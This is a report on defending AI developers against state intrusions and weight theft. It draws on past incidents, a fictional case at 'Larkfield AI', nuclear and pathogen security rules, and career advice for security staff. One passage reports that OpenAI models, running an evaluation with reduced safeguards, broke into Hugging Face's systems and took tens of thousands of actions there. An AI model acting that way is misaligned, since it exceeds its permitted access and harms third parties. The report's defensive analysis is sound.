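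Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) describes how the company investigated an intrusion into its systems and found that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google set about warning them. It also concluded that a main goal of the attack had been to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. The attackers had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but not the text of any messages. Separately, Google discovered that outsiders were routinely reading the email of dozens of activists' supporters without having broken into Google, probably by tricking the users or infecting their computers.

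Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora* notes that the security company McAfee thought the attackers mainly wanted source code. The attackers may have been after both source code and activists, since each victim held different things. An investigator who had settled on McAfee's explanation and checked only the code would have missed the targeting of activists.

Google said the attack came from China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. The next day, in *Google's New Approach*, Villeneuve (2010) called the government's role unclear. Google did not need to settle that question before warning the other victims and strengthening its own systems.

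### Microsoft in 2023 and 2024

The attackers who broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023 got in through an old test account that had no two-step login. They tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, so the failed logins did not trigger a block, and they sent their traffic through ordinary home internet connections. They used the test account to reach an old test application that still had extensive rights in the corporate network, then used that application to give new applications access to mailboxes.

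Microsoft (2024) detected the intruders on 12 January and announced the break-in a week later. It named the group as Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had taken emails from senior leaders and from security and legal staff, and had first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group.

Microsoft's guidance for responders explains that investigators found the intrusion by combining mailbox access records with their knowledge of the group's habits. Searching for known internet addresses would not have worked because the addresses changed too often. The case supports the central idea of Hutchins and colleagues, though the useful clues were in the intruders' behaviour.

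In January Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached source code, customer systems or AI systems. In March it reported that the group had used secrets found in the stolen emails to get into some source-code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased some kinds of attack, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold in February. The January statement may well have been accurate at the time. But "no evidence" means only that investigators have not found access so far, and outsiders should not plan as though there was none.

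### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

No AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed a state break-in during these two years. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had identified a Chinese state group with "high confidence" in 2025, but that group misused Claude to attack other organisations and did not break into Anthropic.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, suffered a serious intrusion in July 2026, though no state was behind it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing. The intruder then gained wider privileges and moved through internal systems, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The following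 week, OpenAI said the agents were its own models, running in an evaluation with deliberately reduced safeguards.

An analyst who took skill and scale as signs of a state would have blamed the wrong party. A team that waited until Monday to discuss a weekend's alarms would also have responded far too late. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model in its defence, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. A company that expects to rely on such a tool should choose and test it in advance.

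### An odd login at Larkfield

At Larkfield AI, the fictional developer, an engineer called Mira maintains the backup that holds a copy of the newest model. At 3:10 one Sunday morning, somebody logs in to her account from a home internet connection 400 kilometres away. Two days earlier, another company had warned Larkfield that a group it tracks was using accounts stolen from engineers.

The analyst on duty writes down several explanations. Mira may be travelling, she may have lent a colleague her password, a criminal may have bought it, or a state may be using it to get the weights. Each case should leave different traces. If Mira is travelling, she will use the account for her usual work. A criminal would probably look for customer data or payment systems, while a spy would probably look for the backup and the security team's messages.

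The analyst finds in the logs that, four minutes after the login, someone used Mira's account to give a new application permission to read her email. Because an intruder could read any email sent to Mira, the analyst telephones her instead. The analyst learns that she was at home asleep at the time of the login.

The analyst can make the reasoning explicit with rough numbers. Perhaps 5% of logins this odd turn out to be break-ins, or odds of 1 to 19. If such a permission appears in 60% of break-ins but only 1% of innocent cases, it multiplies the odds by 60, and the probability of a break-in rises to about 76%. If Mira's denial is ten times as likely after a break-in as otherwise, the probability rises to about 97%. The inputs are guesses, and the method assumes the two clues are independent, but a colleague can challenge a particular number.

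The 97% applies only to the claim that someone else used the account. The analyst has low confidence that the intruder works for a state, because the only evidence is one tip and an interesting choice of victim. No one will know whether any weights have left until someone checks the traffic from the backup. In a good report to the head of security, the analyst presents these judgements separately and explains what would change each one.

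Larkfield does not need to know who the intruder is before acting. Within the hour, it blocks large transfers from the backup and describes the change as maintenance. It saves the logs and moves all discussion of the case to telephones and a separate set of accounts, because the intruder might be reading the security staff's email. Midnight Blizzard, for example, took an interest in Microsoft's security staff. Deciding when to remove the intruder is harder than deciding on these first steps.

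### Watching before evicting

If Larkfield closed Mira's account immediately, the intruder would know they had been detected. They could then switch to any other way in they had and change the behavior that exposed them. At Microsoft, for example, the malicious applications could have kept working after the company closed the first account. Defenders therefore sometimes watch an intruder until they have found every foothold, then remove them all at once.

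Suppose the intruder has five footholds. If Larkfield acts today, there is an 80% chance that it has found any given foothold and about a 33% chance that it has found all five (0.8⁵). After a week of watching, those chances rise to 95% and about 77%. Suppose also that an incomplete eviction leads to theft half the time.

| Larkfield's choice | Chance of theft while watching | Total chance of theft |
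|---|---|---|
| Evict today | None | 34% |
| Watch for a week, with a 2% daily risk of theft | 13% | 23% |
| Watch for a week, with a 5% daily risk of theft | 30% | 38% |

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the daily risk stays below about 4%. Nobody will know the risk that precisely, but the calculation shows what the decision depends on. Larkfield can reduce the risk by first closing the routes for taking data out, and by agreeing on events that would end the wait, such as any attempt to open the weights.

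Watching an intruder makes much less sense when a single action could do the damage. A spy can send out a training method in one message, and an intruder in a laboratory's air-pressure controls could cause a release in minutes. Watching is also a poor way to deal with criminals. According to Mandiant, the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The firm advises clients to clear up even minor infections before the second group starts work. When defenders can't tell whether an intruder is a spy or a criminal, they should usually evict the intruder early.

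On the chosen day, the team closes the stolen accounts, withdraws the malicious applications' permissions, changes passwords and keys, and rebuilds the affected machines within a few hours. Kutscher reports that programs such as BRICKSTORM routinely survive restarts and standard clean-ups on routers and similar devices, which also store little evidence, so replacing a suspect device may be safer than cleaning it. The team should then expect the intruder to try again, as Midnight Blizzard did.

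### Testing the defence

A red team can show whether analysts would notice an intrusion like Larkfield's. Mandiant recommends imitating attackers' latest methods and measuring how long staff take to detect and answer them. These times are more useful than a pass or fail. If analysts noticed the intruder after nine days but the intruder could have taken the weights in three, the company knows what to improve.

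Government agencies could make these tests more demanding because they have attack tools and knowledge of foreign services that private testers lack. Gekker and colleagues suggest partnerships in which such agencies test AI developers' defences, though the agencies would have to protect their tools and the developers would have to protect their secrets. The experts in that study ranked specifications for top-level red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for a testing company that would benefit from this result.

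Decoys can help detect intruders. Hutchins and colleagues include honeypots, fake systems meant to attract an attacker, among their options for the last stage of the chain. A false password or an imitation weights file works the same way. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so an alarm from one deserves immediate attention. If a company hides ten false passwords among 90 real ones, an intruder who tries 15 at random has about an 82% chance of using at least one false one. A patient spy who copies only what a real employee does may avoid them all.

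Rehearsals find problems that have little to do with technology. Larkfield might gather its leaders for two hours and tell them that someone has copied half the weights. They may discover that only one engineer can disconnect the training cluster, that she is on a flight, and that the emergency phone list is on the server they have just shut down. The security team should also switch off a log on purpose and see whether anyone notices, because an intruder may do the same. (Nuclear sites go further and stage mock armed attacks.)

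A passed test is weaker evidence of security than it looks. If ten independent attempts by a red team all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to the routes, skills and time the testers had. For example, a three-week test of the network doesn't show whether staff can be bribed. Staff who knew a test was coming may also have been unusually alert.

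### After a suspected theft

The head of security should tell the chief executive and a lawyer straight away, and then the authorities. Legal duties to report depend on the country, the kind of data and the organisation's contracts, so the lawyer should work them out before an intrusion happens. The organisation should next warn the people whom the stolen material could hurt. A private warning usually helps them more than a press release, and it is less likely to alert an intruder who still has access.

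The Microsoft case shows how much work an intrusion can create for other organisations. The stolen mail included correspondence with American government agencies, and some of it contained passwords. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an order from the US cybersecurity agency, required those affected to replace exposed passwords and keys immediately, and to check their logs for misuse and analyse the stolen correspondence by the end of April. Microsoft agreed to supply details of the emails, and a joint task force offered to act as the federal contact. CISA sent the order to agencies on 2 April, before making it public, but this was 81 days after Microsoft had detected the intrusion. Microsoft had been warning customers as it found their secrets in the stolen mail, but the attackers could have used those passwords before the warnings arrived.

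Governments can help a victim by sharing the addresses and tools that the attacking group uses, or by reporting that they have seen the stolen material elsewhere. But governments may withhold the most important details because these would reveal how they got the information. Some of this information is classified, and Gekker and colleagues point out that a developer without properly vetted staff can't receive it. They suggest that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center share unclassified descriptions of how states target AI laboratories.

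Developers share little with one another either. According to the same study, when one organisation discovers an attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens to them. The experts ranked better sharing second in importance among their priorities. One proposal is a dedicated centre that would remove identifying details from reports of incidents and near misses, then circulate them. Rivals would still have reason to worry about what a report reveals, so the centre would need firm rules about who sees what.

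No one can recall a copied secret, but the organisation can change some of the conditions that make it useful.

| What the attacker may have | What defenders can still do | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Replace them all, including any that partners sent by email | Access the attacker has already used |
| Source code | Repair the flaws that a careful reader would find | The attacker's knowledge of the system |
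| Model weights | Warn those whom the model could help to attack, and watch for copies in use | The attacker's ability to run the model |
| A training method | Protect the next idea better and stop relying on the lead | A rival's understanding of the method |
| Guards' plans | Change patrols, codes and timetables | Knowledge of the building |
| A draft on gaps in vaccine stocks | Help officials to close the gaps sooner | Disclosure of the gaps |

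The response to stolen weights depends on what the model can do. If it is good at finding software flaws, the developer could give software makers urgent access to the same model so they can fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, health and security agencies need to know which steps it makes easier. A theft leaves too little time to prepare either response, so a developer should write these plans while testing the model. RAND left this kind of planning out of its 2024 study, so its benchmarks can't be used to check whether a developer has done it.

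Often the evidence will not show whether a theft took place. Logs may be missing, or a large transfer may have been an ordinary backup. Waiting for certainty would give a thief more time, so the organisation should first take the steps that would be worthwhile even if no theft occurred, such as replacing keys and privately warning a few software makers. It needs stronger proof before making public claims, and should state plainly what investigators know, what they suspect and when they will next report.

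## How nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories do the same work

At Larkfield, the chief executive decides which attackers the company will not try to stop. The operator of an American nuclear power plant cannot make that choice, because the government describes the attacker the plant must defend against and inspects the defence. A pathogen laboratory has more freedom because it assesses its own threats, although the rules list the controls it needs. Both regimes have existed for decades, so we can test them against real failures.

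### The attacker a plant must defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. One covers sabotage that would release radioactivity, and applies to power plants and to two factories that process material usable in bombs. The other covers theft, and applies only to those factories.

The current text of eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* assumes trained attackers willing to kill or be killed, who know which equipment to destroy and carry automatic weapons and explosives. An employee may let them in, switch off alarms or join the fighting. The site must also be ready for a bomb in a truck or boat, an internal threat and a cyber attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2007 revision ordered by Congress added attackers who operate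 in several teams and enter at several points.

The public text omits the number of attackers to expect. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) puts such details in restricted documents, which makes sense because they would reveal how large a force an attacker would need to defeat the guards. Each site designs its own defences against this threat (NRC, 2007).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to write these threat descriptions. In its *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), the intelligence services, police, military and regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. They then exclude those who could not cause unacceptable harm or have no reason to try, and record why. They must not exclude an attacker on the grounds that the existing guards would win, because the operator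 could later remove those guards if the official threat no longer included the attackers they were there to stop.

The officials then group the remaining attackers into types. Each type should combine abilities realistically, rather than include the worst features of every group. Finally, they adjust the result for policy. They usually assume a stronger attacker to allow for gaps in the intelligence, but may assume a weaker one to limit costs. A design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about how much security operators should have to pay for.

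The state has to plan for everything beyond that threat, with the operator's help. Under a separate US regulation, a reactor's owner need not design the plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The government is responsible for stopping another country's army, while the plant's guards prepare for something like a well-equipped terrorist squad, which would be OC3 on RAND's scale.

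### Whether the guards arrive in time

A fence or a locked door only delays attackers. The defence works if guards can reach and stop them before they finish, so engineers compare the delay that remains after the first alarm with the time guards need to check the alarm and get into position.

If attackers, once detected, still need 8 minutes to get through the remaining barriers and the response takes 6, the defence has 2 minutes to spare. The table shows how some changes affect that margin.

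| Situation | Delay left after the alarm | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The first sensor fails and the next one detects the attackers 3 minutes later | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 minute too late |
| A broken camera adds 3 minutes to checking the alarm | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 1 minute too late |
| A new wall adds 4 minutes of delay outside the first sensor | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
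| The same wall stands inside the first sensor | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The new wall is useless if attackers can climb it before anyone knows they are there. A sensor is also useless if its alarm comes too late. Suppose that attackers pass two independent sensors while at least 6 minutes of barriers remain, and that the sensors have an 80% and a 70% chance of detecting them. The chance of a timely alarm is

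1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 94%.

A third sensor at the target itself would add nothing to this figure, even if it never failed. The guards also have to win. If they win 90% of the fights they reach in time, the overall chance of stopping the attack is about 85%.

How long guards have to stop an attack depends on what the attackers want. Guards may still catch a thief who is leaving with the material, but they have to stop a saboteur before the equipment is destroyed.

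### Mock attacks

The NRC tests all this with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors first walk round the site and try out attacks on a model of it, then write scenarios aimed at the site's weaknesses with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. Each site goes through these exercises every three years.

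In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards save the plant, but only after the attackers have "destroyed" some of the equipment they need to hit. The NRC graded the findings from both ineffective exercises as having very low security significance, as it had for all six others since 2018. That grade is surprisingly mild for an exercise the guards lost, although the site must promptly put temporary protections in place.

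Exercise results are less informative about a surprise attack because the plant knows the date in advance. It needs this notice to field a second guard force, which fights the mock attackers while the normal guards protect the site.

On 3 April 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to reorganise its security inspections to use about half the previous resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). After 2028 it plans to observe one exercise run by each plant instead of running its own. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said they would create an unacceptable conflict of interest. The NRC replied that replacing pass-or-fail tests with training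 would greatly reduce that concern, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report.

Lyman's worry has some precedent. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a test the previous year. Removing the pass mark would reduce the temptation to cheat, but also remove a result outsiders could use to judge the plant.

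In June the NRC also proposed loosening the rules themselves. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would require "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", though the commission says the two terms mean the same thing in practice. A reactor would be exempt from most of the physical security rules if its design kept the assumed attackers from causing a large release even when nobody acted to stop them. This is sensible if the analysis of the design is right, since the plant would not need guards to prevent such a release. Public comments were due by 27 July.

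Mock armed attacks do not test cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. Only 26 of the 285 inspection procedures that the NRC completed covered it. That is about 1.6 findings per cybersecurity procedure, compared with fewer than 0.1 for each of the others. Most of the cybersecurity findings were minor, and the commission expects the number to fall as the plants' newer cybersecurity programmes mature. In June 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations for improving the cybersecurity inspections.

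### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons plants, sets its own design basis threat for them. It also runs the Human Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large quantities of bomb material, including those who guard and transport it.

These employees need a high-level security clearance. A supervisor, a medical team, a manager and a security official also each review them every year. The medical review includes a psychological evaluation. Employees also take random drug and alcohol tests and undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test.

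Staff must report their own worrying behaviour as well as their colleagues'. A supervisor who sees a safety or security concern must take the person off sensitive duties immediately while others investigate. Under the rules, this is a precaution and not a judgement of the employee, which makes it easier for a supervisor to act early on weak evidence. An employee who fears losing the job may still hide a drinking problem or a divorce.

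The programme is far more intrusive than the vetting available to AI developers. It is also hard to evaluate, because nobody can count the people who would have stolen something without it. The Energy Department can justify the intrusion more easily than most employers, because the programme applies to a limited group with access to extremely dangerous things.

### Pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program controls dozens of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A laboratory must register before it may hold a listed agent, and needs permission for each transfer to another laboratory.

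Anyone seeking access to a listed agent must first pass a security risk assessment by the FBI. The bureau searches its databases for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or involuntary commitment to a mental institution. The law also bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. The government can refuse someone it reasonably suspects of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years.

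This assessment can identify people with a record, but it is little help in judging whether a scientist with a clean record is trustworthy. Laboratories must therefore do more for Tier 1 agents, which have the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm and include Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The laboratory itself must assess each person's suitability before allowing access to these agents, keep assessing it afterwards, and give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and others.

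Tier 1 laboratories also need at least three security barriers and an alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. This is a much simpler version of the comparison between delay and response time that nuclear sites make, and no regulator tests it by staging a mock armed attack on the laboratory.

Each laboratory names a Responsible Official, who must pass the FBI's assessment and have the authority to act for the whole organisation. The official must be physically present at the site and arrange an annual inspection of every room where staff use or store the agents. If a vial is missing, the official must notify the government immediately and file a full report within seven days. A regulator therefore always knows whom to ask. However, the official has to report on the organisation that pays their salary, which is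 the same conflict of interest that a head of security faces at an AI developer.

Britain relies more on the police and on ministerial orders. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must tell the Home Office before it keeps a listed pathogen. The police can then demand details of its security and of everyone with access, and can require security improvements. The Home Secretary can order the laboratory to exclude a named person, who may appeal to a special commission. The American programme also allows appeals, but the department that refused access hears them. An independent appeal is a better model for secret vetting of AI staff, where the candidate may never see the evidence.

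### What an owner can count

A nuclear site can weigh its material and compare the result with its records. This is a powerful check, but measurements are never exact. If a factory handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements could be wrong by 0.1%, the error might hide a loss of 8 kilograms. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. Sites that process material in bulk therefore also need guards, seals and cameras.

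Weighing is almost useless for detecting the theft of a pathogen, because someone can take a trace, leave the vial looking full and grow more. A single bacterium that divides once an hour becomes more than 16 million in a day. Instead of relying on weight, American laboratories keep an inventory of what is in long-term storage, where it is and who has used it.

Even counting vials is difficult. In 2009 the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom near Washington, although only two laboratories in the world were supposed to hold the virus. Because neither collection had been recorded, an inventory check would not have revealed a theft from either.

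| | Nuclear material | Pathogen | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can count | Weight, within measurement error | Stored vials | Authorised copies |
| What a theft leaves behind | Less material | Perhaps no visible gap | A perfect original |
| What the thief needs | Kilograms, for a bomb | A trace, plus the skill to grow it | One copy |
| How the thief gets more | A reactor or an enrichment plant | Growing it | Copying it, at almost no cost |
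| What recovery achieves | It can remove the danger | Little, if the thief has already grown more | Almost nothing, since other copies may exist |

### Five cases

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it and hammered on the wall. The Energy Department's inspector general reported that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards heard the hammering but took it for maintenance work. Sensors had detected the break-in, but false alarms were common and staff were slow to investigate.

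The activists did not get inside the building, and in 2015 an appeals court overturned their sabotage convictions because they had not interfered with national defence. An armed group might have done much worse with the same delay. Y-12 had barriers, guards and a written plan, but a neglected repair and a habit of assuming that alarms were false weakened these defences.

Stuxnet reached the control systems at Natanz in Iran without anyone fighting past the guards. The systems had no direct connection to the internet, but engineers still needed to move files to them. The security company Symantec found that the malware could spread on USB drives and through the project files that engineers used to program the equipment. Once it was in, it needed no outside instructions. Isolating a network reduces the number of routes in, but the remaining routes still need guarding. The SL5 design for AI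 developers also relies on staff carrying data between isolated sites, so they need to treat each drive with as much suspicion as an internet connection.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, had sent them alone. He had died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Investigators had found four genetic variants in the anthrax in the letters that also appeared in RMR-1029, a flask he controlled.

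The National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It agreed that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but judged the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. The spores in the letters also had not come straight from the flask; someone must have grown a new batch. The council did not review the rest of the investigation, such as records of Ivins's hours in the laboratory, and did not say whether he was guilty.

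This uncertainty shows how hard stolen pathogens are to trace. Investigators can compare recovered plutonium with what a site has lost, but a thief who grows a new culture leaves the original stock intact. If Ivins was responsible, the case also shows the limits of checking criminal records. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later found that his medical history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known of it. The FBI's checks began after the letters, and he kept his access for years under them. The suitability reviews for people with access to Tier 1 agents, introduced in 2012, are meant to catch problems that a criminal records search misses.

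In the fourth case, in July 2025, attackers used a zero-day in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to break into organisations around the world. The Energy Department said the attacks reached it on 18 July and affected the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. It said the attacks affected a very small number of systems, and press reports said no classified information was known to have been lost. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of them working for the state, for exploiting the flaw, but the department did not say publicly who had entered its own systems.

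If the department's account is right, separating secret networks from office software limited the damage. The account calls for caution because it is early and comes from the victim, and such accounts can change, as Microsoft's did in 2024. The weapons agency had some of the strictest physical security in the country, yet it was exposed to the same flaw as any other customer running that version of SharePoint.

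US prosecutors have accused hackers of stealing COVID-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security. In an indictment made public in July 2025, when Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at America's request, they allege that Xu told an intelligence officer in February 2020 that he had broken into a Texas university's network, and that the officer then told him to target the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists. In a 2020 indictment, prosecutors accused two other men of looking for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines and treatments. Indictments are accusations, but the allegation that an intelligence officer chose individual scientists as targets is more specific than most public evidence of espionage.

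The select agent rules would have done little to prevent this. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, and the rules on computers mainly protect the systems that control access to listed agents and hold their records. A laboratory could follow every rule on storing agents and still have unpublished research stolen from a professor's email account.

### What AI developers can borrow

The timing test works well for model weights. Larkfield's limit on outgoing data is the barrier, and its analysts are the guards. In the earlier example, a thief who compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size needed 12.5 days to take them out. If analysts notice after nine days, they have 3.5 days left to find and close the route. If that takes them four days, they finish half a day too late. Larkfield could cut the daily limit, check for large transfers more often or give staff the authority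 to disconnect the backup at once. It can compare these options by the hours each would gain and what each would cost. A 12.5-day barrier would not stop espionage that goes unnoticed for the median of 122 days, because the thief would have all the weights long before anyone noticed.

The test fails for ideas, because an insider can leave with one in their head before any alarm sounds, and for files small enough to send in seconds. In these cases, as with a saboteur in a reactor, the defender must prevent the first access.

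Developers could also appoint a Responsible Official, one named person who would answer for every authorised copy of the weights, inspect each site once a year and report a missing copy to the government within a fixed time. The inventory of copies would resemble a laboratory's list of vials more than a nuclear site's weighing of its material. It would help Larkfield find a contractor's forgotten server, but even a complete list could not prove that nobody had made another copy.

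Mock attacks by outsiders are also worth borrowing, provided the defenders don't see the scenario first, which is a lesson from Y-12. The Human Reliability Program moves people off sensitive work as a precaution, before anyone has decided whether they did wrong. This practice would suit the few people who can copy model weights, but applying the whole programme to thousands of researchers would be expensive and hard to justify.

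The largest difference is who decides which attackers to defend against. AI developers mostly decide this themselves, although they have less intelligence about foreign services than the government does and a commercial reason to assume a weak opponent. A design basis threat for AI, written by a public authority with access to secret intelligence, would fix part of this. Developers would at least be defending against the same attackers, and no company could gain an advantage by leaving out those that are most expensive to defend against.

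But the nuclear model cannot simply be copied for AI, because it makes the state responsible for defending against foreign governments. That division is reasonable for an invasion, which an army can see coming and is equipped to resist. For AI developers, a foreign government is the main opponent, and it will probably get in through a supplier, an employee or a flaw in ordinary software. The state cannot guard those routes as soldiers can guard a border. An authority defining the threat for AI would have to specify which foreign government operations a company must stop by itself, which it need only detect, and what help the state would send after the alarm.

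An AI regulator would also have to update its description of the threat much faster than a nuclear regulator does. Attackers at a nuclear plant still need people, vehicles and explosives, while the abilities of a hacker with an AI model can change in months. A company that has met a regulator's standard may also see no reason to spend more on security. The NRC estimates that the security and fitness-for-duty changes in its 2026 proposal would together save the industry between $557 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to cut costs, and the public would find it hard to judge the result if the details of the threat were secret.

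## What experience prepares people for the work

Guards at a nuclear site can train against an attacker that the government has described. People who defend AI developers have no equivalent training, so employers hire those who learned parts of the job elsewhere. Nobody seems to have compared how well security staff from different backgrounds defend against state attackers, so most advice about which experience is useful is the opinion of practitioners and recruiters.

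### What people learn in other jobs

Engineers who secure a large technology company learn to protect tens of thousands of colleagues without stopping their work. They have also seen how well-run security operates. In *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), Anthropic asks for at least eight years of software engineering experience and a deep understanding of cryptography and of the systems that control who can access what. Such engineers may never have faced an attacker who bribes a colleague, and some rely on in-house tools that a smaller employer can't match. They suit infrastructure and corporate security roles, and some go on to run the whole team.

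Incident responders learn to decide on partial evidence and to write so that a worried colleague can't misread them. In 2016 Russian intelligence hackers sent a false password warning to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign aide replied that the email was "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", according to Bloomfield's earlier career review for 80,000 Hours. The hackers got about 60,000 emails. Responders who work as consultants usually leave once the intruder has gone, so they know less about living with the repairs. They suit detection and response roles, and make good advisers to small institutes.

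People from an intelligence service or a military cyber unit know how a state chooses a target and how long it will wait, which is why RAND wants some of them on the team at its higher security levels. Much of what they know may be classified, so they may have to recommend a defence without explaining why. Some are also used to giving orders, but a developer's researchers expect to be given reasons. People with this background are suited to threat intelligence and red team roles. *Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*, an advert from the AI computing company Fluidstack, is for someone who has tracked particular state or advanced criminal groups as a core part of their job.

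Defence contractors know how to run isolated networks and approved rooms, check suppliers and keep records that satisfy an inspector. But their customers usually chose the rules, so contractors may have little practice in setting them. Bloomfield warns that many organisations have security staff mainly to satisfy regulations, and that these staff often realise they are barely making the organisation safer. Experience in defence contracting suits supplier and compliance work and the management of secure facilities.

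Vulnerability researchers and red-team members learn to distrust a claim that a system is safe until they have tried to break the system. Bloomfield thinks defensive jobs prepare people more broadly, because testers see less of an organisation's security and rarely have to make the repairs. Testers suit red teams, where they can also judge which of the flaws found by AI models matter.

Specialists in hardware and cryptography can make a machine check each piece of software before running it, and then prove to others what it is running. Anthropic has sought an engineer to build this chain of checks, starting with the firmware. The same skills help verify international agreements on AI. 80,000 Hours describes chips that could prove their identity and location to a registry, and packaging that reports tampering. These specialists may have thought less about people. If an employee is bribed to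 approve harmful code, a chip can still prove that it runs approved code.

Counterintelligence officers and investigators suit insider-risk work. They learn to interview people who may be lying or just frightened, and to keep records that will stand up in court. Many must still learn to read computer logs and to work without a government's legal powers. For insider-risk work, Anthropic wants three to five years of investigative interviewing as well as technical skill, and OpenAI wants a technical background for its *Senior Global Security Investigator* role.

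People who have protected nuclear material or pathogens are used to asking how long a barrier will hold and who will respond to an alarm. They also have practice working with scientists who dislike the rules. This background suits physical security, compliance and tracking every copy of the weights. Software that changes every day will be new to many of these people, though not all. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cyber Assurance Assessor (Cybersecurity Technical Staff 1/2)* is an early-career post in a laboratory that checks hardware and software for nuclear weapons work.

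### Security first, AI later

In 2026, 80,000 Hours advised people to get professional security experience before entering the field and learn about AI afterwards. It reasoned that people can teach themselves the necessary AI knowledge, which is mostly conceptual, while the habit of looking for weaknesses takes years to develop. It says the field's worst shortages are of people in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and of the rare specialists who also understand modern AI systems in depth.

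Chaver gives a similar list, but puts mid-career security engineers from AI developers, the largest cloud companies and national security at the top, and adds people who can write technical standards. The agreement between the two lists is only modest evidence that they are right, because both sources recruit for the field and Chaver calls the underlying investigation relatively shallow.

The AI Security Institute, a large British government employer, takes a different view. In its advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July 2026, it says applicants need not be career security specialists. It wants very good software engineers who think like attackers, and it promises mentors and a training budget. That can work in a team with experienced people to learn from. An institute hiring its first security officer has nobody to teach them, so it should follow 80,000 Hours'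 order.

The market was very different in 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser described Open Philanthropy's search for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. It had been looking since February 2018 and had found nobody. Top specialists could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere, and the job offered less prestige and did not match any familiar title. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and was wary of letting a stranger learn its grantees' weaknesses. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people already worried about catastrophic risks would train in security, since they would mind the job's drawbacks less.

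When 80,000 Hours published *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* in April 2023, AI developers were telling the organisation that security roles were important but hard to fill. Since then, the largest developers have mostly removed the obstacles of pay, prestige and unfamiliar job titles, but small institutes still face all three.

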